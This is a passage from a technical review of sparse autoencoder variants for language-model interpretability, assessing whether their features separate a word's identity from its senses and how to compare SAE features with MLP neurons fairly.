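At layer 8 of GPT-2 small, Tokenized SAEs reconstructed activations as well as ordinary SAEs did, with about 25% fewer active features. They also reached the ordinary SAEs' final scores 6 to 10 times faster. In Pythia-1.4B, replacing the activations at layer 12 with an ordinary SAE's reconstruction raised the model's prediction loss by 7.6%, compared with 4.5% for a Tokenized SAE. The main drawback is the memory the table needs. For GPT-2 small, it holds about 39 million numbers, roughly twice as many as the encoder and decoder of a 12,288-feature SAE combined.

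Whether the features became more meaningful is less certain. Dooms and Wilhelm scored 20 features from each of five SAEs without knowing which SAE they came from, on a scale from 1 (single tokens) to 5 (deep semantics). Adding the lookup table raised the average from 1.7 to 3.0 for TopK SAEs and from 1.1 to 2.9 for ReLU SAEs. However, a public SAE without a lookup table scored 2.5, so much of the gain may reflect weak baselines. Dooms and Wilhelm caution that the sample is small.

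They also ran every token through the model on its own, after a start marker. Fewer than 5% of the features in each Tokenized SAE fired on any of these inputs, compared with 76% in layer 8 of the public SAE. But the lookup vectors start from these same inputs, so the features have almost nothing to add there. The test would also miss a feature that fires on "bank" only within a sentence.

Another problem is that the lookup vector can take over a word's usual meaning along with its form. Suppose the vector at "bank" is $3u + s_L$ in the 96% of uses that refer to lenders and $3u + s_R$ in the 4% that refer to riversides, where all three directions are perpendicular and have length 1. The single vector with the lowest average squared error is the mean:

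$$\ell_{\text{bank}} = 3u + 0.96\,s_L + 0.04\,s_R$$

When "bank" means a lender, the remainder is $0.04(s_L - s_R)$, with a squared length of 0.003. When it means a riverside, the remainder is $0.96(s_R - s_L)$, with a squared length of 1.84. A feature that fires on the rare sense therefore greatly reduces a sparse dictionary's reconstruction error, while one that fires on the common sense barely reduces it. If the lookup vector for "lender" also captured that word's meaning, a feature for the meaning "lender" might not fire on either "bank" or "lender", much as in feature absorption. Studying meaning with a Tokenized SAE therefore requires examining the lookup vectors as well as the features.

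### Features that stay active across neighbouring tokens

In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2026) start from the observation that a text's subject changes slowly, while its grammar and word choice change from token to token. They reserve 20% of the dictionary for "high-level" features. As in a Matryoshka SAE, the autoencoder has to reconstruct the activation from these features alone, and again from the whole dictionary.

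The new part is a loss that applies only to the high-level features. Training uses batches of $N$ pairs of adjacent tokens. Let $z_i$ be the high-level activations at one token, $z'_i$ those at the token before it, and $\cos$ their cosine similarity. The loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{contr}} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log \frac{e^{\cos(z_i,\,z'_i)}}{\sum_{j} e^{\cos(z_i,\,z'_j)}}$$

plus the same expression with the two tokens' roles swapped. It falls when each token resembles its own predecessor more than it resembles the predecessors in other pairs. Without the comparison to other pairs, the high-level features could satisfy the loss by never changing at all.

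Bhalla and colleagues tested this on Pythia-160M and Gemma-2-2B. They trained probes on tokens from MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, to predict each token's exam subject, source question and part of speech. Probes on Temporal SAE features predicted the subject and question much better than probes on BatchTopK or Matryoshka features, and predicted part of speech as well or nearly as well. Temporal SAEs also reconstructed the models' activations almost as well. On Gemma-2-2B, the Temporal SAE explained 75% of the variance, the same as the Matryoshka SAE and one point less than BatchTopK.

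The paper calls the exam subject "semantics", but a subject such as European history is a topic. The variations that Bhalla and colleagues tried on Pythia-160M suggest that stronger smoothing doesn't bring the features closer to meaning in any narrower sense. The table shows the change in probe accuracy from the standard Temporal SAE:

| Variation | Exam subject | Which question | Part of speech |
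|---|---|---|---|
| Compare with a random recent token, not the previous one | −0.02 | +0.11 | −0.10 |
| Make half the features high-level | +0.02 | +0.09 | −0.08 |
| Replace the contrastive loss with a plain penalty on change | −0.07 | −0.10 | +0.01 |

When the loss linked tokens up to 24 positions apart, the features became better at identifying the particular question and worse at identifying grammar, while accuracy on the question's subject hardly changed.

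The separation is also incomplete. When Bhalla and colleagues probed the two parts of the dictionary separately, they found information about part of speech equally in both. This is expected, because the high-level features have to reconstruct the whole vector on their own, including the word's identity. Feature 2322 in the Gemma SAE is labelled "words related to Colorado or colon", two words that share their first four letters but no meaning. If the high-level features come first in the dictionary, as they do in the paper's notation, this feature is one of them.

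Smoothness is a poor guide to word sense because a sense belongs to one token. In "She asked for a loan at the bank", "bank" refers to a lender but the token before it, "the", does not. A high-level feature that fires only at "bank" makes these two tokens less alike, which raises the loss. A finance feature that is active throughout the sentence lowers it. Either feature would usually indicate the right sense, but in "After the loan came through, they walked along the river bank", a finance feature might still be active at "bank".

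Bhalla and colleagues saw this kind of carry-over when they joined unrelated texts, with some features still firing after the subject had changed. They suggest that the model itself retains the earlier context, so the training loss may not be the cause. The loss doesn't apply to the low-level features, so sense features could still form among them, but the probes didn't test for this.

### Encoding a passage instead of a token

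Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Token Scale*, give up on single tokens altogether. They split documents into chunks of 32 to 512 tokens, average the activations in each chunk, and train the SAE on the averages. Let $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ be the averages of two neighbouring chunks, and $\hat{x}(\mu)$ the SAE's output for the input $\mu$. Apart from a term that revives inactive features, the two main losses are

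$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{mean}} = \lVert \mu_A - \hat{x}(\mu_A) \rVert^2$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cross}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert \mu_B - \hat{x}(\mu_A) \rVert^2 + \lVert \mu_A - \hat{x}(\mu_B) \rVert^2\right)$$

The Mean-Chunk SAE reconstructs its own input. The Cross-Chunk SAE predicts the neighbouring chunk, which the language model processes separately so that no information passes between the two chunks. A third version, Joint-Chunk, does both but uses only half of its dictionary to predict the neighbour.

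Averaging weakens word identity because different words point in different directions. Suppose the vector at each token is $3u_t + s$, where $u_t$ differs for every word and $s$ is common to the passage. Over $L$ different words, the word part of the average has a squared length of $9/L$, while the common part stays at 1. The word part's share falls from 90% for a single token to 22% for 32 tokens and 7% for 128. Real passages repeat words, so the decline would be slower. More importantly, averaging also shrinks anything else specific to one token, including the sense of an ambiguous word. It preserves what the tokens have in common, such as topic, style or format.

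Predicting the neighbouring chunk narrows this further. Even a predictor with no sparsity limit explained only 68% of the variance in that chunk's average, so a Cross-Chunk SAE will probably miss about a third of it. The missing part includes wording, but also any content in the passage that its neighbour doesn't reflect.

Wang and colleagues trained their SAEs on layer 21 of Qwen3.5-9B-Base, with 65,536 features and an average of 128 active per input. For comparison, they trained BatchTopK and Temporal SAEs on the same billion tokens. A token-level SAE has 128 active features for each token, while a Mean-Chunk SAE has 128 for a whole passage, averaging about 200 tokens, so it can encode much less about individual words.

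#### The feature census

To estimate how many features represent a concept, Wang and colleagues drew 1,000 features at random from each dictionary. For each feature, a language model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, read ten passages from different documents that activated it strongly. The judge didn't know the type of SAE or the activation values. It assigned one of three levels:

- Level 0 means that no rule covers at least six of the passages.
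- Level 1 means that a rule about surface form alone explains at least eight. Such rules include exact words, fixed phrases, names, punctuation, formatting and local syntax.
- Level 2 means that one coherent meaning or function is the best explanation for at least six.

A feature passed if it reached level 2 and the judge also decided that no surface rule was enough to explain it. Of the BatchTopK features, 17.2% passed, compared with 34.8% for Mean-Chunk. With 1,000 features each, the sampling error is at most about 1.5 points, so the difference isn't due to chance. The Temporal SAE scored 16.8%, so rewarding smoothness gave no benefit on this test.

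However, the census favours broad concepts. A feature for "bank" in the sense of a lender tracks a meaning, but the judge could reasonably fail it because one word appears in all ten passages. A feature for texts about finance is more likely to pass. The instructions rule out "generic topical consistency" as an explanation, but it's not clear how a judge should distinguish that from a concept such as finance. The judge also doesn't see activation values, so it can't tell which token activated a feature. This disadvantages token-level features, which may respond to one phrase in a long passage. The doubling is good evidence that averaging produces more features for what whole passages are about, but it is weak evidence about the senses of words.

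#### Retrieval and reasoning without the usual words

In the retrieval test, each query passage had 749 candidates, only one of which, its partner, came from the same document. At most 10% of the distinct words across the query and its partner appeared in both. The partner was among the five candidates with feature activations most similar to the query's 77.0% of the time for Cross-Chunk and 64.1% for Temporal, the better of the two token-level SAEs. Random guessing would give 0.7%.

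These features clearly capture more than shared words. But Cross-Chunk training finds what two passages of one document have in common, and the test measures the same thing. Such passages can also share style and format, so some of the 77.0% may not come from meaning.

The reasoning test addresses Ma and colleagues' finding that supposed reasoning features respond to cue words such as "wait". Wang and colleagues chose one feature from each SAE for each of five kinds of reasoning, including backtracking (revising a plan after an obstacle). They set each feature's threshold so that the feature fired on at most 5% of ordinary documents. A language model then rewrote each test passage twice, once removing only the cue words and once removing only the reasoning. The Mean-Chunk feature detected 66% of the backtracking passages without cue words, while the two token-level features each detected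 under 5%.

That comparison isn't quite even. The words Wang and colleagues removed included those that most activated the BatchTopK and Temporal features, but they didn't do the same for the chunk-level features, which may rely on words that remained. They acknowledge that they built the controls around the token-level baselines. A fairer test would remove the words that matter most to each feature.

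Backtracking is also only one of the five kinds of reasoning. Wang and colleagues combine the results into one score, the average of how often a feature fires on reasoning without cues and how often it doesn't fire on cues without reasoning. The two token-level SAEs, BatchTopK and Temporal, scored 46.6% and 25.9%, while three Joint-Chunk SAEs scored between 59.2% and 64.0%. A feature that never fires would score 50%, which is higher than both token-level SAEs and only moderately lower than the Joint-Chunk SAEs. On the original passages, which include the cue words, the Temporal SAE had the highest detection rate.

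Averaging a token-level SAE's activations afterwards doesn't give the same benefit. When Wang and colleagues averaged BatchTopK's activations over 128-token chunks, the share of passages on which its backtracking feature activated fell by 24 percentage points for passages with only cue words, but it also fell by 31 points for the original backtracking passages.

A chunk-level SAE is poorly suited to studying ambiguous words because it has one set of activations for a whole passage and none for "bank" itself. Replacing "bank" with "lender" in a 32-token chunk directly changes only one of the 32 vectors being averaged, or about 3% of the average, so nearly all the overlap between the two passages' activations would come from the other words. A researcher could put a single token's vector through the encoder, but the SAE was not trained on such inputs, and word identity is a much larger part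 of them than of the averages.

### General features with specific ones beneath them

A different design keeps one set of activations per token and organises the features by how general they are. Muchane, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *Incorporating Hierarchical Semantics in Sparse Autoencoder Architectures*, attach a small dictionary of sub-features to each top-level feature. When a top-level feature is active, at most one of its sub-features can be active too, and the reconstruction is

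$$\hat{x} = \sum_{j\ \text{active}} (z_j\,d_j + c_j)$$

where $z_j$ is the top-level feature's activation, $d_j$ is its direction and $c_j$ is the sub-feature's contribution. The loss also includes the error of the top-level features alone, at a tenth of the weight, so that they are useful by themselves.

In Gemma-2-2B, one top-level feature responds to words about marriage, including the Hindi word "Shaadi", and has sub-features for divorce and engagement. It also fires on the place name "Bridal Falls", which has little to do with weddings. Top-level features can also represent form. At a token in the name of the Smurfs' creator, the SAE combined a top-level feature for words that sound like "pay", a sub-feature for the token "Pey", and another top-level feature for comic books. This separates form and meaning neatly, but it is a single chosen example.

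Muchane and colleagues translated 1,000 English passages into French, Spanish and German and compared the eight strongest features at the last token. In their SAE, English and French shared an average of 3.8 of the eight features, compared with 3.1 in a standard TopK SAE, and French and Spanish shared 5.1, compared with 4.4 (averages calculated from the published differences). The improvement is modest, and there was no control using unrelated passages, so some of the shared features may only represent punctuation at the end of a sentence. Reconstruction also improved, with little extra computation. Unlike the Temporal and chunk-level designs, their SAE doesn't favour features that stay active over long stretches of text, so it could in principle represent "bank" with a general feature and a sub-feature for each sense.

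### Tying features to words

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *VASAE*, wanted features that come with names. The Vocabulary-Aligned SAE pulls each feature's direction $d_i$ towards the nearest token embedding $w_v$. Its loss, for a dictionary of $M$ features, is

$$s_i = \max_v \cos(d_i, w_v), \qquad \mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{recon}} - \frac{\lambda}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} s_i$$

The embeddings stay fixed, but a feature's nearest token can change during training. Afterwards, each feature takes the name of its nearest token.

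In layers 0 to 10 of GPT-2 small, 89% to 94% of the features had an alignment score $s_i$ of at least 0.8. Most features of an ordinary SAE scored 0.1 to 0.2, and none reached 0.8. Both SAEs explained 96.5% of the variance. In Llama-3.1-8B, 92.8% of features were aligned in the first layer. Fewer were aligned in the middle layer, and alignment was limited in the last, which fits the idea that deeper activations are further from the embeddings. Forcing every feature to equal an embedding exactly made the reconstructions worse than using the average activation every time.

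It's surprising that moving most features so close to word embeddings doesn't worsen reconstruction. Perhaps word identity is such a large part of the activations that directions near the embeddings are useful for reconstructing them. Or many of the aligned features may rarely or never fire, so that moving them has little or no effect on reconstruction. This is possible because the alignment rate counts every feature equally, and at most 32 of the GPT-2 dictionary's 50,257 features are active per token. Weighting each feature by how often it fires would help decide between the two explanations.

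A feature named "bank" may encode one sense of the word rather than the word's identity. If $u$ and $s$ are orthogonal unit vectors for the word's embedding and one of its senses, a feature along $3u + s$ has a cosine of $3/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.95$ with the embedding, well above the 0.8 cut-off. A word could also have a separate feature for each sense, since the 119,016 aligned features in the first layer of Llama-3.1-8B share 77,371 names. Zhang and colleagues warn that a token name doesn't explain what a feature does. In one of their examples, a sentence about a café "located on Baker Street", the active features have names such as "located", "location" and "corner", which describe the setting as much as the individual words.

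VASAE also makes Cho and colleagues' decoder-direction detector useless, because training itself brings a feature's decoder direction close to a token's embedding. Only activations can show what a VASAE feature tracks.

### A penalty on lexical identity

As a more direct remedy, Ait Hou and Hwa propose adding a penalty on lexical identity to SAE training, which they think could produce features specific to one sense. They describe the idea in a single sentence, without a formula, and didn't test it. Its effect would depend heavily on exactly what the loss penalised.

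One option is to penalise sense-blind features. In the $3u + s$ example, a dictionary with separate entries for $u$ and $s$ would be penalised whenever the $u$ feature fired, while a combined entry would avoid the penalty. The dictionary would then tend towards one feature for each sense of each word, as Ait Hou and Hwa hope, but "bank" and "lender" would no longer share a feature. This option also needs sense labels during training, and SemCor has about 88,000 labelled words, while Wang and colleagues trained on a billion tokens.

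Penalising every feature that predicts the current token would need no labels. However, a feature for "bank" in the sense of a lender predicts the token as reliably as a feature for "bank" in general, so the penalty would discourage both. The SAE would still have to encode the word's identity to reconstruct the vector, and might spread it over many features that each predict the token only weakly, which would make word form harder to find without removing it.

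A lookup table would remove much of the pressure on features to encode a word's identity, since the table supplies it directly. Combining the table with a penalty therefore seems more promising than using the penalty alone, although the table could still absorb each word's usual meaning.

### Choosing a design

| Question | Suitable SAE | What to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Does a feature track a word or one of its senses? | Ordinary or Tokenized | The lookup vector may contain the common sense |
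| What subject is the text on at this point? | Temporal | Features may stay active after the subject changes |
| Which passages have related content? | Cross-Chunk | Shared style or format can also link passages |
| Does a passage contain a kind of reasoning, however worded? | Mean-Chunk | The feature may rely on words nobody removed |
| How do general and specific features combine at one token? | Hierarchical | A general feature may be about sound or spelling |
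| Which features lie close to a given word's embedding? | VASAE | The name doesn't show which senses activate the feature |

For ambiguous words, an ordinary SAE remains the safest choice, because nothing in its training removes word identity or favours features that stay active beyond one token. A Tokenized SAE trained on the same activations would make a useful comparison. If its lookup table takes over only word form, the feature that fires on "bank" in every sense should disappear, while the features for lenders and riversides should fire on the same sentences as before. If the table also takes over the word's usual meaning, the lender feature should stop firing on "bank", but the riverside feature should remain.

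## Using features to check a claim about neurons

Suppose an ordinary SAE turns out to have one feature for "bank" in every sense and another for lenders. Whether that tells us anything about the neurons in Ait Hou and Hwa's study depends on which of their claims we want to check:

- The *population claim* is about whole activation vectors. Two uses of one word overlap more than two words with one meaning.
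- The *unit claim* is about single neurons. A very small group of neurons encodes sense, while many others respond to a word whatever its sense.
- The *causal claim* is about interventions. Removing sense-selective neurons mostly harms one sense of a word, while removing sense-blind neurons has little effect on either.

### Why the choice of axes can't change the overlap

A list of neuron activations gives the coordinates of one vector. Rotating the axes produces a different list for the same vector, in which each new coordinate mixes the old ones. If $Q$ is a rotation, then $Q^{T}Q$ is the identity matrix and lengths stay the same, so

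$$\cos(Qa, Qb) = \frac{a^{T}Q^{T}Q\,b}{\lVert Qa\rVert\,\lVert Qb\rVert} = \frac{a^{T}b}{\lVert a\rVert\,\lVert b\rVert} = \cos(a, b)$$

The cosine version of $R_{\text{lex}}$ combines four average cosines, so rotating the activation vectors doesn't change it. A layer in which each neuron tracks one word can have the same $R_{\text{lex}}$ as a layer in which every neuron mixes thousands of words and meanings. The population claim is therefore about the activation vector, even though Ait Hou and Hwa measured it on neurons.

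An SAE does more than rotate the axes, because it has more features than the vector has dimensions. But a faithful SAE still can't overturn the population claim. If the columns of $D$ are the feature directions, and $x = Df$ apart from the bias, then

$$x^{T}x' = f^{T}(D^{T}D)\,f'$$

The rebuilt vectors are identical to the originals, so they have the same cosines. Comparing the feature activations directly leaves out $D^{T}D$, which contains the dot products between the feature directions. This makes no difference if the directions are all perpendicular and of length 1, but that is impossible when a dictionary has more features than dimensions.

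The $R_{\text{lex}}$ of feature activations can therefore differ a lot from the $R_{\text{lex}}$ of the vectors. When the vector at "bank" is $2u + s$, a dictionary with one feature for each sense of each word has an $R_{\text{lex}}$ of 0, because the two senses activate different features. But the directions of those two features have a cosine of 0.8, and the vectors they rebuild still have an $R_{\text{lex}}$ of 0.6.

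The unit claim does depend on the axes. Along a direction $v$, Cohen's d between two senses is

$$d(v) = \frac{|v^{T}(\mu_A - \mu_B)|}{\sqrt{v^{T}\Sigma\,v}}$$

where $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ are the mean vectors and $\Sigma$ is the covariance within each sense. Suppose 100 independent neurons each have a spread of 1 within a sense, and the two senses differ by 3 on one neuron and by nothing on the rest. That neuron has a d of 3 and the other 99 have a d of 0. Now rotate the axes so that the difference is spread evenly. Each new coordinate differs by $3/\sqrt{100} = 0.3$, so all 100 are sense-blind and none is sense-selective. No cosine has changed, and the best possible probe on all 100 coordinates is exactly as accurate as before. If neurons look like the second list and features look like the first, both results can be right.

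This suggests counting the sense-selective units again after randomly rotating the neuron activations, a check that takes little compute and that Ait Hou and Hwa don't report. If the counts are similar, they reflect how far apart the senses are in the whole vector rather than a group of specialised neurons. De Varda and colleagues found that the native coordinates of different models line up only slightly better than rotated ones, so similar counts wouldn't be surprising.

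Jaccard overlap also depends on the axes. Ait Hou and Hwa call a neuron active if the size of its activation exceeds the median for that sentence, so half the neurons are active in every sentence and two unrelated halves would have an overlap of 1/3. The four conditions rank in the same order by Jaccard overlap as by cosine similarity. This agreement adds less evidence than it seems to, because the two measures would tend to rise together even in randomly rotated axes.

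### Neurons and features from different places

Ait Hou and Hwa studied neurons inside the MLP block, but the public SAEs they tested reconstruct the residual stream after the block. To connect the two, they measured the outputs of attention heads and found that the conditions ranked in the same order as for the neurons, with similar values of $R_{\text{lex}}$ in early layers. They argue that the lexical effect must carry over into the SAEs, because the residual stream adds up the outputs of attention and the MLP.

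Attention and the MLP can each have a high $R_{\text{lex}}$ while their sum has a low one, because parts of their contributions can cancel. Suppose attention writes $2u + s$ and the MLP writes $-2u + s$. Each has an $R_{\text{lex}}$ of 0.6, but their sum is $2s$, which has an $R_{\text{lex}}$ of −1. Something similar may happen in real models, since Voita and colleagues found that most token-detecting neurons in OPT write a vector pointing away from their own token. The MLP's activations also pass through a weight matrix before they reach the residual stream, and that matrix isn't a rotation, so it can change the cosines too.

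The token embedding, which the residual stream carries forward, probably has the opposite effect. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (Lawson, Farnik and colleagues, 2024) compared residual-stream vectors from adjacent layers over 10 million tokens, after subtracting each layer's average. The vectors were fairly similar, especially in larger models. An SAE at layer 8 therefore has to reconstruct a lot of information that layer 8's neurons didn't compute, and it could have a feature for "bank" even if none of those neurons responded to the word.

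However, when Lawson and colleagues trained one SAE on all the layers together, many of its features were active at only one layer for a given token. So we can't assume that a word feature in a late layer is just the embedding passed along.

A late feature may not even be about the current word. Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, compared each feature's encoder direction with the token embeddings, to find the input tokens that switch it on, and its decoder direction with the output matrix, to find the tokens it promotes. They counted features whose ten best-matching tokens were similar in spelling and in embedding, and whose scores were concentrated on few tokens. In Llama-3.1-8B, features that matched input tokens were very common in the early layers and almost absent after the first third of the model. Features that matched output tokens rose from nearly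 none to over half in the last layer. (The thresholds are relative to one chosen layer, so the trend means more than the percentages.)

A late feature that matches "bank" may therefore help predict that the next word is "bank". Gemma 2 uses one matrix for both input and output, and the input and output comparisons gave nearly the same results. GPT-2 also uses one matrix for both, so this method probably can't separate the input and output roles there either.

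Where the units come from matters, even within one MLP block. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* describes a search for the smallest sets of units that explain how Llama-3.1-8B makes verbs agree with their subjects. Sets of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than sets of coordinates of the MLP's output. The proposed reason is that the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which gives the neuron axes a special status that is lost when a matrix mixes the neurons to produce the output. The coordinates of the residual stream aren't a good substitute for neurons either.

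### What the dictionary leaves out

An SAE splits an activation into its reconstruction and an error, $x = \hat{x} + e$. The error could be large enough to contain most or all of a word's sense. If the vector at "bank" is $3u + s$, the sense $s$ makes up 10% of its squared length. Lawson and colleagues' SAEs, with 32 active features, left 9% of the variance unexplained in GPT-2 small, 21% in Gemma 2 2B and 30% in Llama 3.2 3B.

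Chaudhary and Geiger (2024) show in *Evaluating Open-Source Sparse Autoencoders on Disentangling Factual Knowledge in GPT-2 Small* that reconstruction can lose specific information. They replaced the vector at a city's name with an SAE's reconstruction and tested whether the model could still identify the city's country and continent. In layer 1, an SAE from OpenAI preserved 95% of this information. Of two other public SAEs, one preserved about half and the other almost none.

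A researcher can check for this by computing $R_{\text{lex}}$ and training one sense probe on $\hat{x}$ and another on $e$. If only the probe on $e$ recovers the sense, we can't use the features to learn how the model encodes it.

The error also affects experiments that delete features. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) computes $e$ on the original text and adds it back unchanged, so that the model behaves normally until a feature is altered. But any information in $e$ survives the deletion, so a feature can look less important than the information it represents.

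### Different dictionaries from the same activations

Even a good dictionary is only one of many that would reconstruct the activations well. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on one MLP of Pythia-160M. The SAEs had the same training text in the same order and differed only in their random starting weights. The researchers paired the features one to one so that the pairs were as similar as possible, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They called a feature shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 each time.

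The SAEs shared only 42% of their features. SAEs with 131,000 features on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. The overlap was smaller for wider SAEs and grew with longer training. It was higher for SAEs with a ReLU and an L1 penalty than for TopK SAEs, and earlier studies of smaller ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 had found over 90% overlap.

Training more SAEs helps less than one might hope. Paulo and Belrose trained nine SAEs and found that about 35% of features appeared in only one. If each feature independently had a 42% chance of being shared with any other run, only about 1% would be missing from all eight other runs ($0.58^8 \approx 0.013$), so some features seem to recur reliably while others hardly recur at all. Many of the features that rarely recur are also easy to describe, so a clear description doesn't indicate that a feature will recur.

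This problem is serious for claims about one feature, such as feature 5132, but less serious for rates, because two dictionaries could have different features and still have the same share of sense-blind ones. Ait Hou and Hwa found similar collision ratios in two SAEs of different widths, which is mildly encouraging, but they didn't vary the seed. The GemmaScope collection can't show the effect of varying it, because according to Paulo and Belrose its developers used the same seed for every SAE.

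The number of features in an SAE affects whether it represents form and meaning with one feature or two. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) compared eight SAEs for layer 8 of GPT-2 small, with 768 to 98,304 features. They moved features from larger SAEs into smaller ones. Some of these features, such as one for the phrase "make sure", improved the reconstruction because they added information the smaller SAE lacked. Others worked only as replacements for features the smaller SAE already had.

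They also trained a small SAE on the decoder directions of a large one, to test whether the large SAE's features were made of simpler parts. A feature for Albert Einstein split into parts for scientists, famous people, Germany, electricity, astronomy and words starting with a capital E. A feature for rugby split into parts for sport, Ireland and words starting with R. So a feature in a large SAE can combine spelling and meaning that a smaller SAE separates.

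The decomposition is only approximate, since the parts explained 55% of the variance in the directions. Still, two researchers could disagree about whether form and meaning are separate only because they chose different widths. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing the width to suit the task. For a comparison with neurons, reporting results for several widths would be safer.

### How well a random dictionary does

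Korznikov and colleagues tested how much of an SAE's performance depends on what it learns. Besides keeping the decoder directions near their random starting points, they tried fixing them completely, and in another version they fixed the encoder, so that random directions determined which inputs each feature responded to. They trained all of these on 500 million tokens. The table gives results for BatchTopK SAEs with 73,728 features at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B:

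| Dictionary | Variance explained | Probe on one feature | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 85% | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Decoder kept near random start | 79% | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Decoder fixed at random | 57% | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 48% | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The probe uses the one feature that best separates examples of a concept, such as positive reviews, from other examples. Guessing would score 0.5. The editing score measures whether swapping features changes one fact about something, such as which country a city is in, without changing other facts about it.

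They conclude that the random baselines match trained SAEs, but no single baseline does so on every measure. Among the baselines, the fixed decoder gives the best probe result, and the decoder kept near its starting values gives the best editing result. Across three model layers, two SAE designs and three seeds, the trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 probe comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons, so training does help. But a probe score of 0.69 would look like good evidence of a learned concept to anyone who didn't know that random directions can achieve it.

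Word-identity features are especially likely to appear by chance. If every vector at "bank" has a large component $u$, a random encoder direction that points towards $u$ will tend to fire on "bank" in both senses. A random dictionary would therefore also have some sense-blind features, so a collision ratio means little unless we compare it with the ratio for a random dictionary.

### Studies that compare neurons and features directly

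Chaudhary and Geiger compared SAE features with the 768 coordinates of GPT-2 small's residual stream, which they call neurons. They looked for units of either kind that encode a city's country but not its continent, or the reverse. Copying the values of the country units from a prompt about Tokyo into one about Toronto should make the model place Toronto in Japan but still in North America. They used examples to learn which units to copy, and averaged the accuracy on the two facts.

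In layer 1, the coordinates scored 71% to 72%. The best of four SAEs scored 73%, and the other three scored between 43% and 59%. The coordinates didn't separate the facts well either. To change the country, the method copied 89% of the coordinates, which gave the right country 96% of the time but the right continent only 46%.

Chaudhary and Geiger also used distributed alignment search, which learns a rotation of the axes for a particular task. It scored 94% to 96%. The rotation leaves every cosine unchanged but separates the facts far better than the original axes do. The method had an advantage because it was trained on labelled examples from the same 40 cities as the test. Still, the result shows that the separate directions exist and that neither the original axes nor the SAE features line up with them.

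Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation*, reach a more favourable view of SAEs. They compared GemmaScope features with residual-stream coordinates in Gemma-2-2B, and repeated the work with LlamaScope on a DeepSeek-R1 model. Their concepts were parts of speech, types of name, news topics, emotions and encyclopedia categories. For each unit, they estimated the distribution of its activations under each of $k$ concepts and computed

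$$D = \sqrt{\frac{H(M) - \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} H(p_i)}{\log_2 k}}$$

where $p_i$ is the distribution for concept $i$, $M$ is the average of all $k$ distributions and $H$ is entropy. The score is 0 if the unit behaves identically for every concept and 1 if the distributions don't overlap. For news topics, the average over all units was 0.37 for the coordinates, 0.65 for an SAE with about 16,000 features and 0.71 for one with about 65,000.

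The comparison probably favours sparse units. Fereidouni and colleagues give a score of 1 to any unit whose activations all come from one concept. A feature that fired on a single news story would appear to get a perfect score, even if it had nothing to do with the story's topic. Wider SAEs tend to have more rare features, so their scores could rise for this reason alone. A random sparse dictionary would show how much of the gap is due to sparsity, but the study didn't include one.

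Their interventions, meant to make the model fail on one concept while leaving the others intact, are better evidence. One method reduces each activation according to how likely it is to have come from the target concept, and it was more selective on SAE features than on coordinates in 38 of 40 comparisons. But when they set whole units to zero, SAE features did better in only 19 of 40. Zeroing the features for one part of speech in Gemma damaged the other parts of speech just as much. Ait Hou and Hwa also replaced whole activations, so there's little reason to expect SAE features to do better than neurons in their ablation experiment.

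The verb-agreement study is the only one of the three to use MLP neurons. It mean-ablated everything outside a chosen set of units and checked whether the model still preferred the right verb. About 200 neurons were enough for near-perfect results, roughly the same as the number of SAE features needed. But with an older method of ranking units, it took somewhat more neurons than features.

| Study | Units compared with features | Measure | Those units | SAE features |
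|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chaudhary and Geiger | Residual-stream coordinates | Separating country from continent | 71–72% | 43–73% |
| Fereidouni and colleagues | Residual-stream coordinates | Separability of news topics | 0.37 | 0.65–0.71 |
| *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* | MLP neurons | Units needed for verb agreement | About 200 | About as few |

None of these studies tested word senses. Fereidouni and colleagues could probably do so easily, because their part-of-speech examples come from XL-WSD, a dataset made for word sense disambiguation.

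### A matched test

A fair check of the neuron result would change only the units and keep everything else the same:

1. Train the SAEs on the MLP activations that Ait Hou and Hwa measured, in the same layers. Residual-stream SAEs can be a second comparison, alongside the coordinates of the residual stream.
2. Use the same words and sentences for neurons and features, and choose sentences in which the clue comes before the word. Select units on one half of the sentences and test them on the other half.
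3. Train at least five seeds for each of several designs, such as ReLU, TopK and Matryoshka, at two or more widths. Report the spread between seeds as well as the average.
4. Repeat every count with a random dictionary, with randomly rotated neuron axes and with shuffled sense labels.
5. Measure the reconstruction and the error separately.

The criteria for neurons and features also have to match, and currently they don't. Ait Hou and Hwa require a sense-blind neuron to have above-median activation, while a sense-blind feature has to fire for both senses. They give sense-selective neurons as a share of the whole layer but sense-blind features as a share of those active for the word, so the two percentages can't be compared. A firing rate doesn't suit GPT-2's neurons because they are almost never exactly zero. One workable rule is to take the 20, 50 and 100 units with the highest average activation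 for each word and report the shares of sense-blind and sense-selective units in each set.

Training on MLP activations has another benefit. Each feature's direction then has one entry per neuron, so we can see which neurons it uses. If $d_{ij}$ is feature $i$'s entry for neuron $j$, and the direction has length 1, the effective number of neurons is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1}{\sum_j d_{ij}^4}$$

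A feature's effective number of neurons is 1 if the feature points along a single neuron, and 3,072 if it's spread evenly over a whole GPT-2 layer. This measure connects the features to the claim about neurons, which can't be done with a residual-stream SAE.

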